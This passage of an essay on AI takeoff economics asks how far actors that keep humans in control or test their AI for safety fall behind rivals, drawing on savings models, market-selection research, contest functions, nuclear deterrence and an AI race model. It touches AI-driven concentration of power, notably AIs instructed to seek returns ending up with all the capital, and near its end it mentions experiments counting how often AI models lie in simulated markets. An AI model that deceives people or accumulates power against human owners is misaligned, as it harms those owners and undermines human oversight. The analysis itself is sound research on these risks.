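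Even in a race with one winner, a one-month delay wouldn't be hopeless. Suppose group B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It would finish first half the time without the delay, but only a third of the time with it, because it would need a lead of more than a month. If its safety work then succeeds half the time, it wins with an AI it can trust in one case out of six. The participant saw this as a serious loss, but attributed it to the difficulty of alignment and not to a lasting disadvantage of keeping humans in charge.

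Critch and Christiano left the same point unsettled. Critch expected companies and countries to keep suffering from their failure to coordinate, while Christiano expected them to lose very little from it once they had aligned AI. Group B's disadvantage depends heavily on how many times it is delayed. If it needs a month to test each new generation of AI, and a new generation arrives with every doubling, it will be half the size of group A once group A has grown 10,000-fold by doubling every year. If group A doubles every month instead, group B will be a hundredth of its size at that point. If the first AI that group B can trust is able to check its successors at machine speed, group B loses only the first month.

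## Which investment rates to assume

If a human-values actor had an AI it could trust from the first day, it could stop waiting for approvals, and its growth would depend mostly on how much it chose to save. In the earlier examples, which took the savings rate as given, the actor's loss was small at Christiano's 95% and ruinous at the world's 25%. But during a takeoff, people will choose their savings rates while earning returns that hardly any investor has earned for long. Economists have a standard model of that choice.

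### Saving at a 50% return

The model describes a person's preferences with two numbers. Impatience, p, is how much less they value a benefit for each year they wait for it. The other, q, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as they consume more. If q is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If q is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

Saving a dollar for a year earns the return r. Waiting makes the dollar worth p less, and every 1% by which the person's consumption has grown in the meantime makes it worth another q% less. A person can't improve on a plan in which these cancel out, so consumption grows each year at the rate

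(r − p)/q.

*Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?* (Krusell and Smith, 2014) uses the same equation. Someone who lives entirely off capital and expects a constant return consumes the same fraction of their wealth every year, so their wealth also grows at the rate the equation gives. Dividing that rate by r gives their investment rate.

Suppose the return is 50% and impatience is 2%. If q is 1, a person's wealth grows at 48% a year, which means they invest 96% of their income. If q is 2, their wealth grows at 24% a year and they invest only 48%. A full reinvestor's wealth grows 10,000-fold in about 18 years. In that time, the first person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and the second person's only 83-fold, so a full reinvestor who started equally rich would end up about 1.4 times as rich as the first person and 120 times as rich as the second. If full reinvestors started with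 1% of all wealth, they would end up with 1.4% of it if everyone else had a q of 1, and 55% if everyone else had a q of 2.

Both people are equally patient, but the second saves less because they expect to be so rich. A dollar they save grows to $148 in ten years, but by then they consume 11 times as much as before, so each dollar is worth only about 1/121 as much to them. After also discounting for ten years of impatience, the $148 is worth exactly as much to them as spending the dollar at the start.

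| q | Investment rate at a 5% return | Investment rate at a 50% return | How many times smaller than a full reinvestor that has grown 10,000-fold (50% return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96% | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 80% | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 64% | 28 |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | 120 |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 525 |

The investment rate can't rise above 1/q, however high the return. A person with a q of 2 never invests more than half of their income, even if they have no impatience.

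Faster growth reduces the disadvantage from impatience much more than the disadvantage from a high q. A person with a q of 1 spends 2% of their wealth every year, whatever the return. At a 5% return, a full reinvestor takes 184 years to grow their wealth 10,000-fold, and ends up with 40 times as much as that person. At the 69% return of an economy that doubles every year, it takes only 13 years, and the reinvestor ends up with 1.3 times as much. So a faster takeoff makes Christiano's "tiny" more accurate for people with a q of 1. It helps a person with a q of 2 much less, because a full reinvestor still ends up with at least 100 times as much wealth, however fast the growth is.

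The figure of 120 depends on people expecting the 50% return to last forever. Suppose instead that everybody knows it will drop to 5% as soon as the full reinvestor has grown their wealth 10,000-fold. The person with a q of 2 then saves much more toward the end, to build up wealth while returns are high. The full reinvestor ends up about 17 times as wealthy as them, instead of 120 times. The gap with the person with a q of 1 is still 1.4 times. Even so, reinvestors who started with 1% of all wealth would end up with about 15% if everyone else had a q of 2.

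### Why today's 25% is a poor guide

The world's savings rate of about 25% is a gross figure. It includes spending to replace worn-out machines and buildings, which maintains wealth but doesn't increase it. In the textbook growth model that Krusell and Smith describe, an economy that saves 26% of its output, grows at 3% a year and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year has a net savings rate of less than 12%. In their US data, net saving fell gradually after 1950, turned negative in the recession that began in 2007, and was close to zero for about five years up to 2013.

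During a takeoff, the gap between gross and net could be even wider, because machines might lose their value quickly. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks that cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because next year's model makes it obsolete. Suppose an owner has $100 million of such machines, which bring in $80 million a year. Replacing the lost value takes $30 million, so the net return is 50%. If the owner invested 25% of the gross income, or $20 million, their wealth would shrink by a tenth in a year. If they invested 75%, or $60 million, their wealth would grow by $30 million, which is 60% of the net income. An owner who kept to today's savings rate would therefore get poorer during the boom, which is one reason to doubt that many owners would do it.

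Today's figure also combines people whose saving will matter to very different degrees. Most households live on wages, so after full automation they will have little to save, and their saving habits will hardly affect who owns what. Ownership will depend on the saving habits of the people who own the machines. According to Trammell, the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. People with higher incomes also save a larger share of them, all the way up the income distribution.

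People seem to save more when the economy grows faster, as the model predicts for growing economies. Krusell and Smith compared six decades of American history and found that both gross and net saving were higher in the decades with faster growth, though average growth in those decades ranged only from about 1.8% to 4.5% a year. They also mention figures for several rich countries between 1970 and 2010 that show no such pattern, but this may not mean much because countries differ in so many other ways. We can't tell from either comparison how much people would save at 50% growth.

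### Why 95% isn't safe either

A person with 2% impatience will invest 95% of their income at a 50% return only if q is about 1.01 or less. Krusell and Smith report that economists have not agreed on the value of q, and that most applied researchers use "one or somewhat above one". Christiano's 95% is therefore at the favorable end of the range. "Somewhat above one" could easily mean 1.2 or 1.5, and the resulting advantage would be hard to call tiny. At 1.2, the person invests 80% and finishes six times behind, and at 1.5 they finish 28 times behind.

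Most of what economists know about q comes from ordinary people facing ordinary changes in income, though, and the model gives strange results for a billionaire in a boom. In the model, a person with $100 million and a q of 2 would spend $26 million on themselves in the first year and more than $2 billion a year eighteen years later. Spending that much on yourself is hard. Someone who felt that $10 million a year was enough would behave more like an actor with a fixed bill, whose investment rate climbs toward 100% as their wealth grows. So the model probably understates how much very rich owners would save.

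It may understate how much altruists would save by even more. Extra luxuries are worth less and less to their owner, but the millionth person to escape hunger benefits as much as the first. For somebody who mostly wants to help as many people as possible, q could be close to zero until everyone has been helped. At a 50% return, anybody whose q is below 0.96 would reinvest everything for as long as the return lasted, because a dollar saved would always do more good than a dollar spent. Shulman's Eudaimonians behave this way, which suggests that the people who care most about filling the future with happy lives are the least likely to fall behind.

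That kind of altruist would have to let people go hungry today to help more people later, which many would find monstrous. Most human-values actors would surely feed people first and save afterwards. They can afford this as long as returns are high, but an actor's q then depends on what it does once everyone is fed. If it keeps raising living standards in step with its own wealth, as a government facing elections might have to, it is back to something like the lower rows of the table.

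### The most patient household

Small differences in saving can decide who owns everything if they last long enough. The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some households were more patient than others, the most patient would end up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) that this holds in the steady state of an economy where households live forever, never change how patient they are, and can't borrow against their future wages.

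The argument depends on capital earning less as it becomes more abundant. Suppose one household's impatience is 2% a year and another's is 4%. Both save at first, because returns are high. Once the return falls below 4%, the second household would rather consume now than wait, so it spends its capital until none is left. The first household keeps saving until the return reaches 2%, then keeps its wealth constant.

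This takes a very long time. At a 2% return and with a q of 1, a household with an impatience of 4% that lived off its capital would lose 2% of its wealth a year, or half of it every 35 years. Becker's result is about where an economy finally settles, and a takeoff could be over before anyone noticed the shift in wealth.

In a takeoff the return might not fall for many years, since robots would stay useful as their numbers grew. The economist Takashi Hayashi points out that at a constant interest rate, some households see their wealth shrink to nothing or to bare subsistence, while the rest get richer without limit. At a 50% return almost everybody would be in the second group, because few people are too impatient to wait a year for 50% more. So even the losers in this kind of selection would become enormously rich if they owned anything to begin with.

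Becker's impatient households can live on wages after their capital is gone, but after full automation they would have no wages. On the other hand, newcomers can stop the most patient from owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that new people keep joining without any capital, and whose existing members ignore the newcomers' interests. If machines can substitute for workers, and q doesn't vary with wealth, the economy can settle with the most patient owning all of the capital or with others owning some of it too. Bouché and Pakhnin assume that labor still earns something.

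In another model by Krusell and Smith, people's impatience drifts between roughly 3% and 5% a year, which is enough to produce a wealth distribution like that of the United States. This small range has large effects because its influence accumulates over generations. In an 18-year takeoff with a 50% return, if q were 1, the most patient of these people would end up with only about 1.5 times as much wealth as the most impatient.

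### Who survives in markets

Owners also differ in how well they understand the world, and someone who saves diligently but invests in the wrong companies can still end up poor. Economists have long argued that markets move money from such people to those who know better. Critch and Christiano disagree about which traits an owner needs to avoid dwindling to nothing, and the research on this argument addresses the same question.

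The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient investors in one kind of economy, only those with accurate expectations survive. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to show that when markets are complete, patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs entirely determine who survives, so q has no effect. Markets are complete when people can trade insurance against every possible event. If this result applied to a takeoff, the table above would be irrelevant in the long run.

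But it also requires the economy's total output to have an upper limit. In Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), a survey of the field, a simple example shows that q starts to matter once output keeps growing. If everyone has accurate beliefs and the economy grows at a steady rate g, the survivor is the investor with the lowest value of

p + q × g.

This sum is the return an investor needs before they are willing to let their wealth grow as fast as the economy. Investors who need a lower return will grow their wealth faster than the others.

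Suppose one investor has an impatience of 1% and a q of 2, and another has an impatience of 5% and a q of 1. When the economy grows at 2% a year, the first needs a return of 5% and the second needs 7%, so the first wins. When it grows at 50% a year, the first needs 101% and the second only 55%. The ranking flips at a growth rate of 4%. A takeoff could therefore shift wealth from families and institutions that had outlasted everyone else through patience to people who are less patient but whose desire for more fades more slowly as they get richer. The latter could include altruists who want to help billions of people, or Critch's power-maximizers.

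*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If they have the same preferences as everyone else, they eventually disappear, but in realistic calculations the process is "excessively slow". This result concerns mistaken forecasts, not thrift, so it supports Christiano only by analogy. Yan also found that if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market. This is closer to Critch's worry, because a small difference in preferences can outweigh a large difference in understanding of the world.

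Even the link between accuracy and survival depends on details that nobody can check in advance. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds that when two investors have the same preferences but different beliefs, the better forecaster is sure to win if output is limited or if q stays below some ceiling however much people consume. If q keeps rising as people get richer, the worse forecaster can keep a substantial share. Consumption has never grown 10,000-fold within one lifetime, so we have no evidence about whether q would rise if it did.

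Real markets aren't complete either. For example, nobody can buy insurance against their country losing an AI race. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, foolish investors can wipe out sensible ones. Suppose some investors are wildly optimistic about AI companies and bid up their shares until they are a bad investment. At those prices, a sensible investor is right to save less and consume more now, but the optimists save more and end up owning everything. Blume and Easley's survey also describes an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and the market drives out a patient investor whose beliefs are correct.

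Selection can also act on companies, not only on their owners. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a shorter survey, discusses a model by Dutta and Radner of companies that face random losses. A company that serves its owners as well as possible pays out any reserves above a certain level as dividends, so a run of bad luck eventually bankrupts it. A company that holds more back has some chance of lasting forever. After long enough, practically all surviving companies are ones that were not trying to do the best for their owners.

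This is probably the closest thing in economics to the production web. The surviving companies last because they keep money that their shareholders would have preferred to receive. They don't produce more than the others or treat anyone badly. But in the model this takes a long time, and the shareholders of the bankrupt companies do well in the meantime because they receive the dividends.

For the same reason, a company's accounts reveal little about how much its owners save. A fast-growing AI company may pay no dividends and put every dollar it can raise into data centers, while its founder sells 5% of their shares every year and spends the money. If the company grows at 50% a year, the founder's holding grows at about 45%, which is an investment rate of 90%. If the buyer of those shares never sells, control gradually passes to the buyer, even though the company's published investment rate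 stays at 100%.

### Who would own a fully automated economy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extend this reasoning. They expect that if machines can do all the work and nobody redistributes wealth, almost everything will eventually belong to people who were among the richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. Within that group, it will belong to those who save the most and invest for long-run growth. Families won't be able to recover from a generation that spends too much, because the next generation can't earn the money back by working.

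They expect the rich to respond by limiting their own ability to spend. Families can already set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and it may be easier to bind an AI to a plan than a person. Charitable foundations could do well too. American law generally requires a foundation to spend at least 5% of its assets every year, which would stop it from growing if its return were 5%. At a 50% return, it could still reinvest 90% of its income. By the time a full reinvestor had grown 10,000-fold, it would be only about 2.5 times as rich as the foundation, and the money the foundation spent could have gone to people in need.

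Expecting a takeoff might change how much people save before it begins, but the direction isn't obvious. Workers who expect wages to disappear have a strong reason to save now. People who already own a lot of AI stock and expect to be very rich in ten years have a reason to spend now, particularly if their q is high. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about their share of the future, and not only about how much they will have, to start accumulating capital as early as possible. People who want power for its own sake care about their share by definition, so they may be the most likely to follow this advice.

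Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel have described an extreme case. For capital to grow without limit, its return must stay above the sum of two rates, however much capital already exists. The first is the rate at which machines lose value, and the second is the return savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. If machines lose 30% of their value a year, each new machine would have to bring in about 33% of its cost every year, forever. If land or energy became scarce enough to push the return below that level, accumulation would stop. Owners of capital might then receive 70% or 80% of all income, and workers would get the rest.

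This is a reasonable objection to a forecast about the very long run, but it offers little reassurance to owners who save less than their rivals. Christiano's example needs only 13 doublings, which returns could support without staying high forever. And in the kind of economy Becker analyzed, where accumulation eventually stops, the most patient household still ends up with all of the capital. Wages, however, would be protected if Albrecht is right.

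Another objection is that the owners may not be people. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that growing inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions. But they also assume, mostly without saying so, that humans will continue to own most of the capital, remain in control of their decisions, and live under governments that respect property on any scale. If AI systems could own property, Zvi expects the best returns to go to AIs instructed to seek them. Those AIs would end up with all the capital even if everyone respected what humans owned.

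An AI that saved everything would gain very little ground on human owners who had a q of 1 and earned the same return. So Zvi's prediction depends mostly on whether humans would earn the same return. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers will eventually give equally good advice to everyone with the same budget. A commenter on their essay thought that humans would be at a growing disadvantage, because a fast transition keeps creating new kinds of capital and an outsider can't buy a little of everything. The AIs would understand the new opportunities first. If this left humans with a return a tenth lower, they would lose far more than by spending 4% of their income.

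### What the savings are for

Markets reward saving regardless of its purpose. Blume and Easley compare this to biology, where natural selection acts on the traits an animal displays and not directly on its genes. If a patient owner invests 96% of their income, their wealth grows equally fast whether they mean to fund hospitals or just enjoy being rich.

The 4% of income that the patient owner doesn't invest could do a lot for people. With a q of 1 and an impatience of 2%, the owners of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital would spend 2% of their wealth, or $8 trillion, in the first year. If they spent all of it on other people, it would almost be enough to give everyone on Earth $3 a day. A little over six years later, their wealth and spending would have grown about 20-fold, and 2% of their wealth would pay for everyone to consume as much as the average person does now. Because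 these owners would still be investing 96% of their income, keeping humanity alive would hardly conflict with keeping up with full reinvestors.

Patient owners would have to be willing to spend their consumption budget on strangers, and patience does not make people generous. The savings model fits a selfish miser as well as a philanthropist. If a takeoff left all the wealth with patient human owners, everyone else could still end up with nothing, even though all of those owners had human ends of some sort. The cause would be the owners' lack of generosity, not a competitor without human values.

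Other people might not care about keeping up. Zvi would be delighted to have 1,000 times as much as now and never grow old, even if other people owned galaxies. Plenty of decent people would probably agree and let their share shrink. But when they stop saving, other people's shares grow, and the people most determined to keep their share may include many who want power and have no plans for using it. If half of all human wealth belonged to contented people who invested 48% of their income and half to philanthropists who invested 96%, full reinvestors who started with 1% of everything would own about 3% after their wealth grew 10,000-fold. The philanthropists would own nearly all the rest. The contented people would own about 1%, but they would be 83 times richer than when they started.

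The difference between a patient owner and a purposeless one would become visible when growth slowed. A patient owner with a q of 1 always spends 2% of their wealth a year. That is 4% of their income when the return is 50%, but all of it if the return later falls to 2%. Their wealth then stops growing, even though their preferences haven't changed. A purposeless owner still reinvests everything, so at a 2% return its wealth doubles relative to the patient owner's every 35 years. A patient owner who came through the takeoff only 1.4 times behind could therefore be about ten times behind a century later.

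## When a small lead becomes decisive

An actor that ends a takeoff with a rival 1.4 times as wealthy can still look after its people very well, unless being slightly poorer causes it to lose everything else. That could happen if growth gets faster as an actor gets bigger, if the two go to war, or if they compete for something that only one of them can have.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Under exponential growth, large and small economies grow at the same percentage rate. A larger economy would grow faster if it could improve its technology faster. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains the acceleration of the world economy over the past 10,000 years this way. More output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. This feedback loop stopped when richer societies began having fewer children, but AI could restart it, because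 an economy can use its output to build machine workers.

The simplest equation for such growth is

dW/dt = aW²,

where W is an actor's size and a measures how well it turns size into growth. Whenever W doubles, the percentage growth rate doubles too. Dividing both sides by W² shows that 1/W falls at the constant rate a. An actor that starts at size 1 therefore reaches

W = 1/(1 − at).

Suppose a rival has a = 1, and another actor of the same initial size has a = 0.99 because it gives up 1% of its growth for the sake of people. When t is 0.9999, the rival has grown by a factor of 10,000 and the other actor by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or about 99. The rival is then 101 times as large. Under exponential growth, the same 1% handicap would have put the rival only 10% ahead by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

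| Growth of the rival | Its lead under exponential growth | Its lead if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2% | 9% |
| 100-fold | 5% | 2 times as large |
| 1,000-fold | 7% | 11 times as large |
| 10,000-fold | 10% | 101 times as large |

Most of the gap opens at the end, because the rival goes from 100-fold to 10,000-fold growth in the last 1% of the time. This equation also greatly changes the result of Christiano's example. By the time the average actor has grown 10,000-fold, the one that invests 95% instead of 99% has grown only 25-fold, not 6,900-fold.

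This is the best mathematical argument for Critch's side, but it doesn't favor neglecting people in particular. The outcome depends only on a multiplied by starting size, so starting larger helps exactly as much as having a proportionally higher a. An actor whose concern for people lowers its a by 4% can make up for that by starting a little over 4% larger. If it starts 10% larger, it leaves its rival far behind. Large countries and companies usually differ in size by much more than a few percent, so accelerating growth mostly favors whoever is already larger.

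The square in the equation is also an extreme assumption. If growth depended on W to the power of 1.5, the rival would finish 4 times as large as the other economy, and at a power of 1.25, only 1.4 times as large. Physical limits on growth can also keep the lead small. Suppose both economies start out doubling once a year and can never double faster than about once a month. Growth then stops accelerating after the first 12-fold increase, and the rival is only 19% ahead when it has grown 10,000-fold. If the limit is one doubling a week, the rival ends up 1.8 times as large. But if growth accelerates from today's pace, a doubling every 30 years or so, to one a week, the limit takes effect too late to prevent a large lead, and the rival finishes 95 times as large.

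### Trade and copying

In these calculations, each actor's growth depends only on its own size. If two actors traded freely and shared all their technology, the growth of each would depend on their combined size instead. Their growth rates would rise together, and the rival would again be only 10% ahead after growing 10,000-fold. For a small lead to become decisive in this way, the leader has to keep the benefits of its growth from spreading to other actors.

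It is hard for one country to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, because that takes more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and Forethought points out that if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The United States might also pass that threshold by itself. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar change could take the United States to about 70%.

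Breaking off trade would still hurt, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubles every year would take 19 months to recover, but one that doubles every week would take 11 days. A government that wanted dominance might easily accept the loss.

Stopping others from copying would be harder. A rival can take a robot apart, hack a laboratory, or train its own AI on the answers that a better one gives to paying customers. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. If an American AI taught German workers to build self-replicating robots, those robots and the ones they built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined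 and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

One commenter on Forethought's article expected leaks to become rare in a fast takeoff, because no human would know the secrets and human spies couldn't join a company staffed entirely by AIs. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But this secrecy wouldn't protect anything the leader sells.

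An actor that doesn't care about people has an advantage here. Cutting off friendly democracies would make them poorer, and Forethought expects many Americans to find that unappealing. A small group that had seized power in a coup would have fewer qualms. Still, an alliance of democracies might cut off authoritarian countries, believing that this protected human values. American restrictions on chip exports are already a step in that direction.

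The members of such an alliance might hesitate for fear of being shut out next. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can shut out the other 25. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A single company would find it even harder to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Forethought considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of equipment and nine months before anyone catches up. If the equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to Binder's estimate, it would be worth only $1.7 trillion.

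### Simulated leads

Technological leads have usually faded. The essay that introduces *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organization RAND, gives Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples. In the study, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would grow instead. In 4,000 simulations of two competing blocs, the leader starts between three months and two years ahead in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware. The leader can then learn to build better AI by using AI more, and can spend its higher income on more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower catches up by copying.

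In about a fifth of the simulations, the lead was the kind that fades. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. Even a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in roughly 42% of cases, compared with 60% for a two-year head start.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such a gap is in reality. They depend mostly on whether a lead in AI quality feeds its own growth, and Sytsma drew that setting at random from a range in which more than 60% of the values are positive. A hundredfold gap appeared in nearly 80% of the simulations with a positive value and about 5% of those with a negative value. If better AI won't speed up its own improvement by enough to outpace copying, decisive leads should therefore be rare.

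The same setting largely determines whether a follower can recover. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich and then restricts the leader's access to chips and other hardware. The toughest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases where the lead was self-reinforcing, compared with 93% of cases where it wasn't.

The leader in these simulations has no particular values and wins because it was early, so an actor with human values could just as well win. Concern for people would hurt that actor if testing its AI delayed it by a few months. In a simulation where being ahead helps an actor get further ahead, those months could matter more than decades of spending on food and hospitals.

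### War between high savers and low savers

A small difference in saving could matter a great deal if it decided who won the wars Christiano feared between high-saving and low-saving blocs.

Economists study such questions with contest functions, formulas that turn the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared formulas based on the ratio of the two sides' resources with formulas based on the difference. In a common version of the ratio formula, a side with strength A beats a side with strength B with probability

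Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + Bᵐ).

The number m measures how decisive strength is. If m is 1, a side with 55% of the total strength wins 55% of the time. If m is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins.

| Advantage of the stronger side | Chance of winning if m = 1 | If m = 2 | If m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| 45% | 59.2% | 67.8% | 97.6% |

The last row is roughly the gap that would open between two initially equal blocs if one invested 99% of its income and the other 95% until the first had grown 10,000-fold, assuming their military strength matches their wealth. A 1% advantage barely helps, since m would have to be about 220 for it to give the stronger side a 90% chance of winning.

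A small percentage lead matters more if the chance of winning depends on the absolute difference in strength. Suppose an army with 101 divisions has a 60% chance of beating an army with 100. If both armies grow tenfold, the lead is still 1%, but the stronger side now has ten extra divisions, and a standard difference formula gives it a 98% chance of winning. Under this formula, any constant percentage lead eventually becomes decisive if both sides keep growing. Few researchers have tried to find out which formula fits real wars, so nobody can say with confidence whether a 1% lead would matter.

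A side that would probably win a war may still prefer peace, because wars destroy things. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the winner would take the rest. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so attacking would leave either side poorer on average. If m is 10, a side that owns 10% more than its rival has a 72% chance of taking the remaining 80%. Attacking would therefore leave it with an average of 58% of the original total, more than the 52% it owns now.

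When m is 10, the bloc that invests 95% starts with an even chance of winning and ends with a chance of about 2%, and it can foresee this decline. If it expects an attack sooner or later, it has a reason to strike first, while the odds are still even. So a difference in saving that has little effect in peacetime could help to start a war, and the bloc with human values might start it. That bloc could also move money from schools to missiles, which would make it safer but leave less for the people it wanted to protect.

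Financial markets may add to a military lead. In a model by Pflueger and Yared (2025), countries that lose wars are more likely to default on their debts, so lenders charge the weaker country higher interest. The difference in rates grows when war becomes more likely. Lenders in this model consider only whether a country will repay them, not how it treats its people. As in the contest formulas, the stronger side benefits whatever its values are.

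### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons make wealth a much poorer guide to which country gets its way. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are strict limits on what the United States can force Russia to do. In the contest formula with m at 10, a side 15 times as strong would be practically certain to win. But Russia could destroy American cities even after an American first strike, so winning would be worth very little.

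If this kind of deterrence lasts, a human-values actor can fall far behind and still protect its people. Saving 95% instead of 99%, or keeping everyone out of poverty, creates a gap that is tiny compared with a factor of 15.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down nearly every missile. Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will make this easy. Submarines are hard to find because they are very quiet and the oceans are vast and noisy, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 50 hidden submarines and mobile launchers would still have a 40% chance of missing at least one. The defender can also respond to better sensors with decoys and jamming.

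That response takes time, however, and Lalwani acknowledged that a fast takeoff could change the outcome. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes how this might happen by the mid-2030s. AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, and the leading country might then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build defenses. A lead of months could be decisive in that case, although a 1% difference in wealth still would not be.

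Deterrence favors the ruthless in another way. Winter-Levy described contests between nuclear powers as depending less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side will run the greater risk. A government that doesn't mind losing millions of its citizens can take greater risks than one that does. But willingness to take risks also depends on the stakes. A country defending its people's survival may well be more determined than one that wants another province, which is partly why nuclear threats have worked better for protecting territory than for taking it.

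### Racing for a single prize

Competitors may also give up caution to win something that only one of them can have. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

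A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the second by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − L. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the second team gains by overtaking if s is greater than L/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level no higher than L/e.

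With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.05 can maintain a safety level of only 0.05, so it has a 95% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead and enmity are both 0.5, it can be completely safe. The table shows the overall chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Race | If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own | If everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
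| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, because teams that discover they are close together have the most to gain by cutting corners on safety. A higher μ, which in this model means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, reduces the danger.

The most capable team wins in all these cases. Carelessness gives no team a lasting advantage because all the teams adjust to it, but a team that refuses to adjust does badly. If two teams with full enmity don't know their capabilities, and one insists on complete safety while the other keeps to the safety level of 0.5 that the model predicts, the careful team wins only one time in eight. A ruthless team in second place never wins, but it can still do harm. If it considers losing as bad as a disaster, a careful leader has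 to take more risks to stay ahead of it.

All of this depends on how much the losing team would lose. If it could build its own version a few months later and keep most of its influence, e would be small, and even a team with a narrow lead could be cautious. In a multipolar takeoff, several actors already have advanced AI, so the race would have to be for a later system that could shut everyone else out.

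### Claiming the solar system

Unclaimed resources in space could be another such prize, and *How to make the future better* notes that a single company, as well as a country, might take them. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system or only 60%.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends partly on how quickly industry grows in space. If it doubles every year, a country that starts six months before its rival will have 1.4 times as much industry, and would get 59% of anything the two divide in proportion to their industry. If it doubles every month, the same head start gives the country 64 times as much industry and a share of more than 98%.

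A November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, discusses other advantages of arriving first. Good orbits are scarce, early arrivals have more chances to learn from mistakes, and a country that can mine and build in space no longer has to launch everything from Earth. The episode also covers whether the United States could use its rockets to keep rivals out of space, perhaps with help from missile interceptors in orbit. Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers, or attacking launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

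Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagreed about how important space would be. One thought that the first actor to start building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Another guessed that growth on Earth could accelerate so much that somebody would become dominant before leaving the planet.

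An actor that ignores people might reach space sooner, since it could freely use Earth's fuel and land. But existing leads are far larger than anything it could gain that way. According to Forethought's podcast, the United States will likely have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is in regular use. If it then stopped expanding that capacity in order to look after its people, and the rest of the world doubled its own every year, catching up would take more than six years.

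## What has been measured about the cost of keeping to values in competition

How far a human-values actor falls behind depends on its overhead, which no experiment has measured directly. A proper test would take two groups of otherwise identical companies, require one group to look after people, and let both compete until one had clearly outgrown the other. The closest experiments put AI models into simulated markets, where researchers can count how often the models lie. Some evidence also comes from AI companies that gave something up for safety in 2026, and from investors who refuse to own certain businesses.

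### Models trained to win over an audience

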